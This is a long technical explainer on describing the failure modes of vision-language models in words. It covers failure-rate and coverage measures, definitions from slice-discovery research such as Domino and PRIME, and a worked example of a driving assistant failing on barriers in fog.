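# Describing the failures of vision-language models in human-understandable terms

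## What it means to describe a model's failures in words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures, and researchers are testing them to help guide cars and household robots. Many of their mistakes follow patterns. For example, a model may repeatedly miscount objects or misread upside-down text. Describing such a failure in human-understandable terms means putting the pattern into words, such as "road barriers in fog", so that someone who has never looked at the model's errors knows where to expect the next one.

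Developers used to find these patterns mostly by hand. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that manual work is costly, does not scale and is biased towards what people notice, usually the most prominent objects in a scene. Automated methods do some or all of this work by searching for inputs on which a model repeatedly fails and describing in words what those inputs have in common.

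### Two kinds of vision-language model

Two designs dominate the field, according to *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers. In one design, the model places images and texts in a shared space. The best-known example is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and similar inputs should get similar lists.

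The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. Treat each list as an arrow, and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. If an image had the embedding (3, 4) and a caption had (4, 3), the similarity would be 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. A caption at (4, −3) would score 0, because its arrow is at a right angle to the image's. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

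Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, and training raised the cosine similarity of those pairs while lowering that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings. The trained model can choose between captions by taking the one most similar to the image. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026), in *MultiInpaintCOCO*, test this ability with pictures that differ in a single object, such as one of a man feeding an elephant over a fence and another in which he feeds a giraffe. The model fails when the giraffe caption has a higher similarity to the elephant picture than the elephant caption does.

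Models of the other design take a picture and a question and reply in text. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in most recent models, a vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings and a large language model writes the answer from them. The two designs share parts. Manea and colleagues note that Gemma and Qwen, two families of answer-writing models, use vision encoders from SigLIP 2, a later model with a design like CLIP's. A blind spot in an encoder can therefore reappear in a model that looks quite different to its users.

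### One wrong answer, a failure mode and a description

A failure mode is a recurring kind of input on which a model fails much more often than usual, rather than a single wrong answer. A description is the wording a person or program uses to identify that kind of input. The description is a claim about the failure mode, so it can be false, too broad, or too vague to use even when the failure mode is real.

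Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) made much the same distinction in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, an early study of CLIP's text encoder. If the encoder gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same embedding, that is an individual failure. They collected many such pairs and had a language model summarise them. One summary was that models do not distinguish quantifiers such as "few", "some" and "many". This description helps much more than a list of pairs about cups when someone wants to write a new pair, such as one about books on a shelf, and test whether the encoder confuses those too.

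Suppose a company tests a driving assistant on 1,000 street images. The assistant is the target model, meaning the model whose failures the company wants to find. For each image, it answers whether the car should stop, slow down or continue. A verifier, which is a rule or another model that checks the answers, marks 80 of them wrong. Someone then sorts the images by whether there is a barrier ahead and whether there is fog. Such properties, which a person can recognise in a picture, are called concepts.

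| What the image contains | Images | Wrong answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier and fog | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Barrier, no fog | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Fog, no barrier | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Neither | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| All images | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The failure rate of a description is the share of matching inputs on which the target model is wrong. For "barrier in fog" it is 30 out of 50, or 60%, against 8% for the whole test. Neither concept alone raises the rate much. The assistant is wrong on 4% of images with neither. A barrier adds 6 percentage points to that rate, and fog adds 4. If the two effects added up, the assistant would be wrong on about 14% of the images of barriers in fog, or 7 instead of 30. The description needs both words because the combination accounts for most of these failures.

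A second figure, the coverage of errors, is the share of all the model's errors that fall under a description. "Barrier in fog" covers 30 of the 80 errors, or 37.5%. Of the other 50, 28 occurred in images with neither a barrier nor fog. Widening the description raises coverage but usually lowers precision. "Barrier", with or without fog, applies to 150 images and covers 40 errors, half of the total, but its failure rate is only about 27%. "Street image" covers every error, but its failure rate is only 8%, so it is useless as a description.

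A real model has failed in a way close to the invented case. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes REVELIO, a system that searches combinations of chosen concepts in simulated scenes. One combination that made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail was a distant barrier in fog. The model called for an emergency stop although the barrier was 15 to 25 metres away. Most people who heard "it fails on barriers in fog" would probably picture the opposite mistake, a car driving into the barrier. A description that names only the inputs leaves unclear whether the model brakes too readily or not readily enough, a difference that matters considerably to a driver.

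### What a description is for

An engineer who knows that the assistant fails on barriers in fog can collect the right data by filming roadworks on foggy mornings or rendering them in a simulator. Only 50 of the 1,000 test images show this combination, so another 1,000 ordinary street images would add only about 50 more.

The same descriptions can limit where people use a system, or warn them while they use it. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, lists known weaknesses in a sentence each. The model may misread rotated text and images, struggles with panoramic and fisheye pictures, and may give only approximate counts of objects. A developer can act on this list, for instance by turning scanned pages upright first. But the guide gives no failure rates, so the developer cannot tell whether the model misreads a rotated page one time in fifty or one time in two.

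The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and that NHTSA does not class as a VLM. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, under the description in its title. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either missed conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only just before impact. A follow-up letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions were beyond what the system could handle. The letter also defines "reduced visibility" more narrowly, as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear for itself, and a footnote says that wipers and headlights may be enough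 to deal with ordinary rain and darkness.

Even so, calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how often the system drove through fog or glare without trouble. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give the total distance driven but not the distance driven in fog. The invented table, unlike the real case, includes a count of the images on which the assistant did well.

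Descriptions also help predict future failures. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the errors of leading VLMs into 12 types, including counting, spatial relations and chart reading. It reports that different models largely share these types and that a simpler model can learn to predict the type from the input alone. The simpler model can then give the larger one a hint before it answers. Other predictors work without words. Existing methods typically rely on a confidence score or an extra classifier, as Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailSAE*. A low score may be enough to make a driver take the wheel, but the driver can't learn from it which roads to avoid.

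Most testers already have other useful records of a model's errors. The list of 80 wrong answers is complete, but the reader has to find the pattern. An accuracy score, 92% for the invented assistant, is useful for comparing models but can conceal large differences between them. Over 14 languages, Manea and colleagues found nearly equal average scores of 59.6% for Qwen 2.5 VL and 59.9% for the smallest SigLIP 2 model they tested, but on Japanese captions the scores were 60.7% and 45.0%. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. It may show that the assistant's answer depended on the barrier, but it can't give a failure rate because it covers only one image. It also works poorly for fog, which lies over the whole scene and has no region of its own to colour.

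### Where a model fails and why it fails

Counting errors can show whether the assistant fails on barriers in fog, but the table cannot show whether the fog causes those failures, however many images it includes. The fog might hide the barrier from the vision encoder. Or the encoder might register the barrier, but the language model might not use that information, or might have learned to answer as if roads are clear. The fog may also be irrelevant. If all 50 pictures came from one van with a badly mounted camera, the camera could be the cause, and the assistant might identify foggy barriers well in pictures from any other vehicle.

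Evidence from inside VLMs suggests that similar-looking errors have different origins. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined three VLMs on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. In 68 to 91% of the wrong answers, the models' middle layers encoded the correct answer. Yet when Zhang altered the activity of whole layers there, the final answers did not change meaningfully, so the models apparently did not use this information. Zhang sorts the errors into failures to perceive, failures to use what the model has encoded, and cases in which prior expectation overrides the picture. These categories are rough, since a classifier could learn to tell them apart at rates only somewhere above 60%.

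Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether models recognise the individual elements of the driving scenes they get wrong, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised most of them but still failed on at least 80% of the scenes. If a model like that "fails on barriers in fog", it would often be wrong to conclude that it cannot see barriers in fog.

How much the cause of a failure matters depends on what someone wants to do. A warning or a ban on driving in fog only requires knowing where the model fails, as long as the conditions of use stay like those of the test. Repairing the model depends much more on knowing the cause. Training on extra foggy images may help if the encoder misses the barrier, but do little if the model detects the barrier and misjudges its distance. All nine Tesla crashes fit one description, but NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's analysis, an update to the part of the system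 that detects poor visibility might have affected only three of them.

People can also use a description to explain too much. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed stretch of Californian freeway, amid flares and emergency lights. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not established that any visual limitation caused the crash, or even that the self-driving system was on, so there is not enough evidence to add it to the list as a tenth case.

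Anyone who wants to rely on a phrase like "barrier in fog" must therefore first decide how high the failure rate must be, over how many images, and how exact the wording must be. Then a person or a describing model writes the description. A describing model is a second model that tags, captions or summarises the target model's failures. Testing the description requires new images of foggy barriers, because the description came from the old ones. It also requires pairs of images that differ only in the fog, and readers who can pick out the right scenes from the words alone. After that, the company can collect its data, restrict the car or warn the driver, and count the errors again.

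## When a described failure counts as interpretable

In the invented driving test, the assistant was wrong on 60% of the images of barriers in fog and on 8% of all images, so almost any definition would count "barrier in fog" as a failure mode. "Fog" alone is less clear. The assistant got 42 of the 200 fog images wrong, or 21%, but it did no worse than average on foggy streets without a barrier, so all of the excess errors come from the 50 images that contain both. Researchers have proposed several definitions since 2022, and "fog" is a failure mode under only some of them. Most of this work concerned image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "fox", rather than VLMs.

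### How much worse the model must do

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, looked for slices, meaning subsets of a dataset whose members share some property. They set two requirements. The model had to underperform on the slice, and the slice had to be coherent, meaning that a concept familiar to an expert in the field unites its members. Their example comes from chest X-rays. Some models that detect collapsed lungs rely on the drains that doctors insert as treatment, so they often go wrong on patients without one. A physician knows at once what "patients without chest drains" means. The first requirement has a formula:

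accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

The margin ε was 10 percentage points for the classifiers they trained. Coherence has no such formula, so they secured it by building their test slices from labels that people had already given the images. This doesn't help when nobody has labelled the property that matters. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) criticizes the lack of a proper measure of coherence that works without such labels, and proposes one that uses only the geometry of the data. But a group could be compact in that sense without its members sharing anything a person could name. *HiBug2* (2025) explicitly requires the members of a failure group to share visual attributes that people can interpret.

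A slice can be both weak and coherent even if the phrase a program attaches to it is wrong, because neither requirement concerns the wording.

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, applied the test to the words instead. They started from a list of candidate sentences, such as "an image taken at night", and counted a sentence s as describing a failure mode if

ω(s) < ω(avg) − β

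Here ω(s) is the model's average performance on the images that match the sentence, and ω(avg) is its average on all images. The margin β sets how severe a failure must be. The default is 0.2 standard deviations of the model's performance across images. In the invented test, where each answer scores 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(0.92 × 0.08), or about 0.27, which makes β about 5.4 percentage points. Any description with a failure rate above 13.4% would then qualify, including "fog".

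This rule compares a slice with the whole dataset, while Eyuboglu and colleagues compared it with everything outside the slice. The two gaps are related:

average − inside = (1 − p) × (outside − inside)

where p is the slice's share of the dataset. "Barrier" matches 15% of the invented images. The assistant is 22 points worse on them than on the rest, but only 18.7 points worse than its average. For a slice that filled half the dataset, the gap to the average would be only half the gap to the rest, so a widespread weakness can slip under the margin.

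The choice of dataset matters even more. Csurka and colleagues tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained on clear daytime photographs. "Taken in a foggy weather" described a failure on two of their datasets, but not on ACDC, a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, probably because the average there already reflects so much bad weather that fog doesn't stand out. "With road barrier on the road" qualified only on ACDC. Under a relative definition, the claim that a model fails in fog is incomplete without naming the dataset used for comparison.

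An absolute threshold avoids this problem. For REVELIO, Chaudhary and colleagues defined a failure mode as a set of concepts C with

f(C) ≥ τ

where f(C) is the probability that the VLM answers wrongly on a random scene containing those concepts. They set τ at 60%. This suits a safety engineer, who cares how often the car goes wrong rather than how far it departs from its own average. For a weak model, however, it singles out very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered wrongly on 45.1% of randomly chosen driving scenes, and 38% of the random concept sets counted as failure modes. A traffic cone or a bus stop qualified by itself. For Gemini 3 Flash with little thinking time, the figure was between 1% and 3.5%. The definition also has no minimum number of images. The researchers estimated f(C) from five scenes, so three wrong answers were enough, and a combination with a true failure rate of 30%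 would pass by luck about 16% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reject fixed thresholds altogether. Error rates vary so much between patterns that a good threshold is hard to choose, they argue, and a high rate may result from sloppy grouping. Working with object detectors, they required errors to become more likely as an object fits the description more strongly. A VLM answers whether the description fits, and its raw scores for the two possible answers give a number between 0 and 1:

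c = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" would give a fit of 0.88. The method sorts the objects by fit and discards those at or below 0.5. It then slides a window along the rest and fits a line to the errors at each position. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means that error rises by more than 2 percentage points when fit rises by 0.1.

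The slope test is a loose version of checking that a larger dose has a larger effect. A failure passes if errors rise steeply over one stretch, even if they level off or fall elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.5. In both versions, c measures a VLM's confidence that there is fog, which may not rise with the fog's thickness.

### Whether the description needs every word

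None of these rules prevents a description from carrying spare words. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, added a condition that does. Their descriptions consist of a class, such as "ape", and a set S of up to four tags that a tagging model has found in the pictures. S is a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- at least s images of the class carry all the tags in S
- A(S) ≤ A(class) − a
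- A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + bₙ for every tag t in S

A stands for accuracy. The first condition guards against flukes, and its threshold s was 30 or 100 in most of the experiments. The second sets the required drop in accuracy, a, which was usually 30 percentage points. The third, minimality, requires that removing any one tag leave an easier set of images. The required difference bₙ was 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four, so each tag in a longer description has to contribute less.

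The paper's clearest example is a classifier that recognised 86% of apes overall. On new images, it recognised only 41% of apes with all three of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". It recognised 55 or 56% of apes with any two of the tags, and 69 to 73% of those with any one. Removing a tag always raised the recognition rate by at least 13 points, so the description needs all three.

"Barrier in fog" passes the same test. Removing "fog" lowers the failure rate from 60% to 26.7%, and removing "barrier" lowers it to 21%. The definitions sort the invented descriptions as follows:

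| Description | Failure rate | Eyuboglu and colleagues: over 10 points worse than the rest | Csurka and colleagues: over 5.4 points worse than average | Rezaei and colleagues: 30 points worse, 30 images, minimal | Chaudhary and colleagues: at least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in fog | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barrier | 26.7% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fog | 21% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
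| Fog, no barrier | 8% | No | No | No | No |

Whether a described failure counts depends on the settings as much as on the definitions. If s were 100 instead of 30, "barrier in fog" would fail the third test because it matches only 50 images, and the assistant would have no failure modes.

Minimality also has a weakness, because the set without "fog" still includes the foggy images, which raise its failure rate. Suppose 45 of 50 barrier images were foggy and the assistant got 27 of those wrong, but none of the five clear ones. Removing "fog" would lower the failure rate from 60% to 54%, which is less than 10 points, so the rule would reject "fog" as unnecessary even though every error occurred in fog. Comparing foggy barriers directly with clear ones would reveal the difference, but five clear images are too few to rely on.

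A required drop in accuracy is also hard to meet when a model's accuracy is already low. In one experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, a classifier recognised only 33% of waterbirds, so a 30-point drop would have meant an accuracy of 3% or less. Their list of failure modes nevertheless includes waterbirds with the tag "wood", at 10.5% accuracy. Reading the rates in such lists is safer than trusting the heading.

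Without minimality, one failure can appear many times in a list. The leading driving failures that Chaudhary and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Flash include a distant obstruction with a cyclist, the same pair at clear noon, and the same pair in fog, so the weather evidently isn't essential. In household scenes, the top five results of one search all combine a tipped glass with a barefoot child in no danger, with or without extras such as a wet floor or a closed cabinet. Counting these as five failure modes would overstate how much the search had found. Csurka and colleagues had the same problem when a language model wrote their candidate sentences. Alongside "taken at night", it produced variants such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night", which received similar scores.

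### Descriptions that lead to new failures

Tong and colleagues judged a description by what someone could do with it. They asked a language model for failures of CLIP's text encoder that were specific enough for a person to reproduce reliably. A language model then wrote 82 new pairs of sentences from each description. The success rate was the share of pairs that the encoder wrongly treated as nearly the same:

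success rate = pairs with cosine similarity above 0.88 / all new pairs

The threshold was set at 0.88 because, above about that level, image generators tend to produce the same picture for both sentences. Of 14 descriptions, 12 succeeded at least half the time and seven at least three-quarters of the time.

The wording of a description affected how often it succeeded. For failures that three language models all found, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 80.2% of the time and GPT-3.5's 69.5%. Language models prompted to predict the encoder's weaknesses without any examples produced only two of the 14, and the average success rate was 29.3%.

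Only this definition requires the description to hold for inputs nobody has collected yet, but it has no baseline. A success rate of 50% would mean little if half of all sentence pairs of that kind passed anyway, and the 29.3% for uninformed guesses is only a rough substitute. The result also depends on how well the second language model writes pairs. For a VLM that answers questions, the test would also need new pictures and a verifier.

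### A checklist

Together, the definitions and the gaps in them suggest six requirements for an interpretable description:

- It uses concepts that its readers share.
- It predicts failures on new inputs.
- It is specific: it leaves out most of the inputs that the model handles well.
- It is minimal.
- It is correct about the cause, if it names or implies one.
- Different people who read it pick out the same inputs.

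"Barrier in fog" clearly meets the first requirement for drivers, as "patients without chest drains" does for physicians. To test the second, the company could film 50 more foggy barriers. If the assistant gets 28 of them (56%) wrong, the description meets this requirement too. If it gets only five wrong, the original result was probably due to chance or to something peculiar to the original images.

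To test whether the description is specific, the company can compare the failure rate among images that fit it with the rate among the rest, which is 50 errors in 950 images, or 5.3%. It can also try a broader wording, such as "barrier in bad weather". Suppose this adds 60 images of barriers in rain or snow, and the assistant is wrong on six of them and right on 54. The failure rate for the broader description falls to 33%, so the narrower wording is more specific. Removing each word has already shown that the narrower wording is also minimal.

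None of the definitions includes the last two requirements. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of concepts shows what is hard for a model but not why. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that most methods take their wording from a second model that has no connection to how the target model reached its answer, so the description may give the wrong cause for an error. *CB-SLICE* avoids this problem by studying classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the label from those concepts alone, which most VLMs don't do.

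### Scoring descriptions automatically

A search can return hundreds of descriptions, too many for people to check, so researchers have devised scores that a program can compute, including two from Csurka and colleagues. Suppose a method groups 20 of the driving assistant's errors and attaches three phrases to the group. "Road barrier" fits 16 of the images, "fog" fits 14 and "grey sky" fits 18.

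The coverage ratio is the average share of the group that each phrase fits:

coverage ratio = (16/20 + 14/20 + 18/20) / 3 = 0.8

Unlike the coverage of errors, the hardness ratio concerns a single group. It is the share of that group's phrases that pass the margin test on the whole dataset. "Barrier" and "fog" pass. If the assistant fails on 9% of all images with a grey sky, "grey sky" does not pass, so the hardness ratio is 2/3. Deleting "grey sky", which fits the group best but has almost nothing to do with the failure, would raise the hardness ratio to 1 and lower the coverage ratio to 0.75.

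The simplest method that Csurka and colleagues tried on real street scenes picked the sentences closest to each group of difficult images. It had the best coverage ratio, but its hardness ratio was very low on a dataset of Indian roads, where it chose sentences such as "with vehicle on the road". Their other methods removed or marked down sentences that fitted similar, easier images equally well.

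Both ratios depend on knowing which phrases apply to which images. Where labels were missing, the researchers prompted two VLMs and accepted a match only if both outputs were yes. This procedure agreed with human labels 83% of the time, mainly because it correctly rejected about 90% of the phrases that did not apply, but it missed 62% of those that did. A hardness ratio computed from these matches could therefore use only a minority of the relevant images.

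Rezaei and colleagues proposed three scores that need no yes-or-no matching and instead use the cosine similarity between the description and each image, as embedded by a model such as CLIP. For example, three images inside a group might have similarities of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, while three images outside it with the same label have similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20.

The first score is the mean similarity inside the group, here 0.29. This is well below the maximum of 1 but above the average of about 0.17 that Csurka and colleagues found between their sentences and images. The second is the standard deviation of the similarities inside the group, here about 0.016. A small standard deviation suggests that the description fits all the members about equally well. The third, AUROC, is the probability that a random image from inside the group fits the description better than a random one from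 outside. The inside image fits better in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 would mean that the description doesn't distinguish the group at all.

None of these three calculations uses the target model's answers. For example, the description "an open road in fog" could closely fit all 150 foggy images without a barrier and hardly any others, which would give a high mean, a small spread and an AUROC near 1. Yet the assistant fails on 8% of those images, the same as its average. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't depend on which images a method has proposed as failures, and they see this as an advantage because it lets them compare methods that find different failures. The scores measure whether descriptions fit images, but they should be used after a test of the failure rate, not instead of one.

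PRIME beat Domino on these scores on several datasets, but its descriptions fit the groups partly by construction. It forms each group from images that share certain tags and then uses the same tags as the description.

A newer score from Konforti and colleagues does bring in the model's answers. Their misprediction coherence measures whether the errors in a group all go the same way:

MC = 1 − H / log L

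L is the number of possible answers, and H is the entropy of the wrong answers, which is zero when they are all the same and greatest when they are evenly spread. Suppose the driving assistant, with its three possible answers, makes 30 errors on foggy barriers. If it answers "stop" in 27 of them and "slow down" in three, MC is 0.70. With 15 of each, it is 0.37. When MC is high, the description can include the direction of the mistake, for example "brakes too hard for barriers in fog". The researchers average MC with a measure of how closely the group's members cluster, and mark down very small groups, but the combined score still rates the group rather than the wording of its description.

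### Short descriptions and long ones

Adding a concept usually raises the failure rate. In one of the datasets that Rezaei and colleagues used, for descriptions with three tags, accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on new images with all three tags, 25 points on those with at least two, and 15 points on those with at least one.

The longer a description is, the fewer images it tends to match. Suppose ten of the foggy barrier images were taken at night and the assistant got nine of them wrong. "Barrier in fog at night" would have a failure rate of 90%, but it would cover only 11% of all the errors, and changing one answer would move the rate by 10 points. Anyone who tests enough groups this small will find some that reach 90% by chance. Rezaei and colleagues stopped at four tags because longer combinations left too few images. Of the 132 failure modes they found for 17 kinds of animal,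 104 had one or two tags and only four had four tags. When they set stricter thresholds for group size and drop in accuracy, they found fewer failure modes, but those generalized better to new images.

An extra concept can also make the inputs easier for the model. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash failed on 5.7% of scenes with both a nearby obstruction and a traffic cone, compared with the 39.7% they had expected from its results on each concept separately. The figure comes from only seven combinations, but it suggests that a short description such as "nearby obstruction" can leave out exceptions that a driver would want to know about.

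The best length for a description depends on who will use it. A driver has to remember it and recognise the situation in time, so "barriers in fog" may be more useful than a list of five conditions, even if the list is more accurate. An engineer ordering new training images can use the longer list, since a vague order would return many images the model already handles.

However, adding tags to a description doesn't necessarily make it more exact. Zhang and colleagues point out that combinations of tags miss relations between objects. "Bicycle" and "car" match a bicycle behind a car as well as one in front of it, though only the first may be hard to detect. Tags can also leave unclear which object they describe. Rezaei and colleagues note that "white" may refer to the animal or to the background. A language model could turn the tags into a sentence that reads better, but it might attach the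 colour to the wrong thing. For their scores, Rezaei and colleagues therefore kept the tags as a bare list, as in "a photo of ape black branch", which is clumsy but doesn't describe the ape as black.

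## Grouping the failures first and naming the groups afterwards

The oldest automated way to describe a target model's failures is to sort its errors into groups of similar images, then look for a phrase that fits each group. For the invented driving assistant, a program would start from the 80 wrong answers, find that about 30 of the images resemble one another, and then look for a phrase that describes them.

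With this approach, nobody has to suspect fog beforehand. But it relies on images with similar embeddings sharing something a person could name. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2022 and 2024 for image classifiers or for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They later applied the idea to VLMs that answer questions.

### Clustering images together with their errors

Domino, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, was the first of these methods to describe its groups in words. It begins by embedding every image with CLIP or, for medical data, a similar model trained on scans and their reports.

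Next, it fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions by the target model. How strongly an image belongs to a group depends on

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

where the vertical bar means "given". The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose a foggy barrier calls for "slow down" and the assistant answers "stop". Two equally common groups could take the image. Its embedding fits group A twice as well as group B (0.2 against 0.1), and "slow down" is the right answer for half of each group. But the assistant answers "stop" on only 20% of group A and on 80% of group B. With γ at 0, only resemblance matters, and A wins by two to one. With γ at 1, the scores are 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 for A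 and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 for B, so the image goes to B, where the assistant usually makes this mistake.

Finally, Domino describes each group with a phrase from a list of thousands. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Suppose embeddings have two entries, one for how much an image looks like a street and one for fog. A group of foggy streets averages (0.8, 0.5), and all streets average (0.8, 0.1). The phrase "a street" lies at (1, 0) and "fog" at (0, 1). Without the subtraction, Domino would pick "a street", which scores 0.8 to fog's 0.5 but doesn't distinguish the group from other streets. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.4), so Domino picks "fog", which scores 0.4 while "a street" scores 0.

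To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures they could already name. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made one kind of image rare in the training data. In others, they tied the correct label to something irrelevant or corrupted the labels of one subgroup. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

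It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. The detailed naming results cover only photographs and count synonyms as correct. In those results, the correct name ranked first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of slices with an irrelevant cue and 39.0% of slices with corrupted labels. It was among the top ten phrases about half the time.

The method picks the right phrase out of thousands a third of the time, which is far better than chance. But someone using it on a real model doesn't know the correct names, so they can't tell which of the method's names are right. The planted slices were also easier to name than many real ones, because each matched a label already in the dataset.

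For slices with an irrelevant cue, the mixture model did worse than a simple baseline that sorted images by their correct label and the classifier's prediction. This is probably because such a cue produces one dominant kind of error. In the chest-drain example, a list of the collapsed lungs that the classifier missed would come close to matching the slice.

### Finding a direction instead of a cluster

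In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used a boundary instead of clusters. For each class, they embedded a set of labelled images with CLIP and trained a support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates the images the target model got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and images farther along it should be harder for the model.

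Captions can be scored in the same way, because CLIP places them in the same space. Let r be a generic caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and c a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The method computes

ĉ = (c − r) / |c − r|

so that only the added words count, and chooses the caption for which ĉ points most strongly in the failure direction. For a weak classifier of small photographs, white cats on grass were in fact one of the failures it found.

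In one test, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the evaluation data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, for example most beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method ranked the correct caption first for 80% of the classes and in the top two for 95%, but each class had only five candidate captions, so random guessing would have put the correct caption first 20% of the time. Domino's list of candidates was much longer.

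The boundary also gives a rough measure of whether the errors share a pattern. If they do, the support vector machine should predict new errors well. Its accuracy did rise as the researchers strengthened the link between age and gender in the training data.

A chest X-ray example shows that a direction can be informative before anyone has described it in words. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the images that the method flagged were blurrier and darker than the rest. By looking at the images and records rather than a caption, Jain and colleagues found that 60% of the flagged images were taken from front to back, compared with 38% of all images in the class. The usual back-to-front X-ray is clearer but requires a patient well enough to stand. The classifier may therefore have been treating the patient's position as a sign of illness.

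The method's main weakness is that it gives each class only one direction. If the driving assistant fails both on barriers in fog and on cyclists at night, one direction has to represent both failures, which Jain and colleagues name as a problem for future work. Rezaei and colleagues add that people must assemble the candidate captions separately for each dataset, which kept them from testing the method widely. On face photographs, where a detailed list of captions existed, the method's descriptions still scored slightly better than those of PRIME, Rezaei and colleagues' own system.

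### Contrasting hard images with easy ones

A phrase that fits a group of failures can fit the successes just as well, so Csurka and colleagues compare the two. Their method splits the images into hard and easy sets by the model's accuracy, or by its confidence if there are no labels. It clusters each set separately, usually into 15 groups, and pairs every hard cluster with the nearest easy one. The paired clusters should have similar content, so any difference between them is a plausible reason for the failures.

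They compared four ways of choosing the sentences. Suppose a hard cluster consists mostly of barriers in fog, and its nearest easy cluster of ordinary streets. The invented similarities below would lead each method to a different first choice:

| Sentence | Similarity to hard cluster | Similarity to easy cluster | Difference | Method that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of a street" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | TopS |
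| "with a road barrier" | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 | SetDiff |
| "in foggy weather" | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | FPDiff |
| "of a harbour" | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | PDiff |

TopS, the baseline, uses no contrast and takes the sentence closest to the hard cluster. SetDiff removes every sentence that fits the easy cluster (similarity above 0.25), then takes the remaining sentence closest to the hard cluster. PDiff takes the sentence whose similarity to the hard cluster most exceeds its similarity to the easy one. This is similar to Domino's naming step, but uses the nearest easy cluster instead of the class average. As the harbour example shows, PDiff can pick a sentence that fits neither cluster but fits the easy one even less. FPDiff prevents this by ranking the differences only among sentences that fit the hard cluster.

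No method was best on every dataset. FPDiff was best or nearly best at naming real failures on a varied set of street scenes and on photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in unusual surroundings. SetDiff did better on images of Indian roads, though its sentences fitted fewer of the images in each cluster.

On ACDC, the collection of scenes in bad weather and darkness, comparing hard clusters with easy ones hid a real failure. TopS found that failure, described as "taken at night", but the other three methods missed it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images, so the comparison cancelled out the darkness. Splitting the images by a measure of true accuracy instead of confidence recovered "taken at night" but lost other correct sentences, including "with motion blur". The nearest easy cluster is evidently a useful comparison only if it differs from the hard one in the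 attribute that causes the failure.

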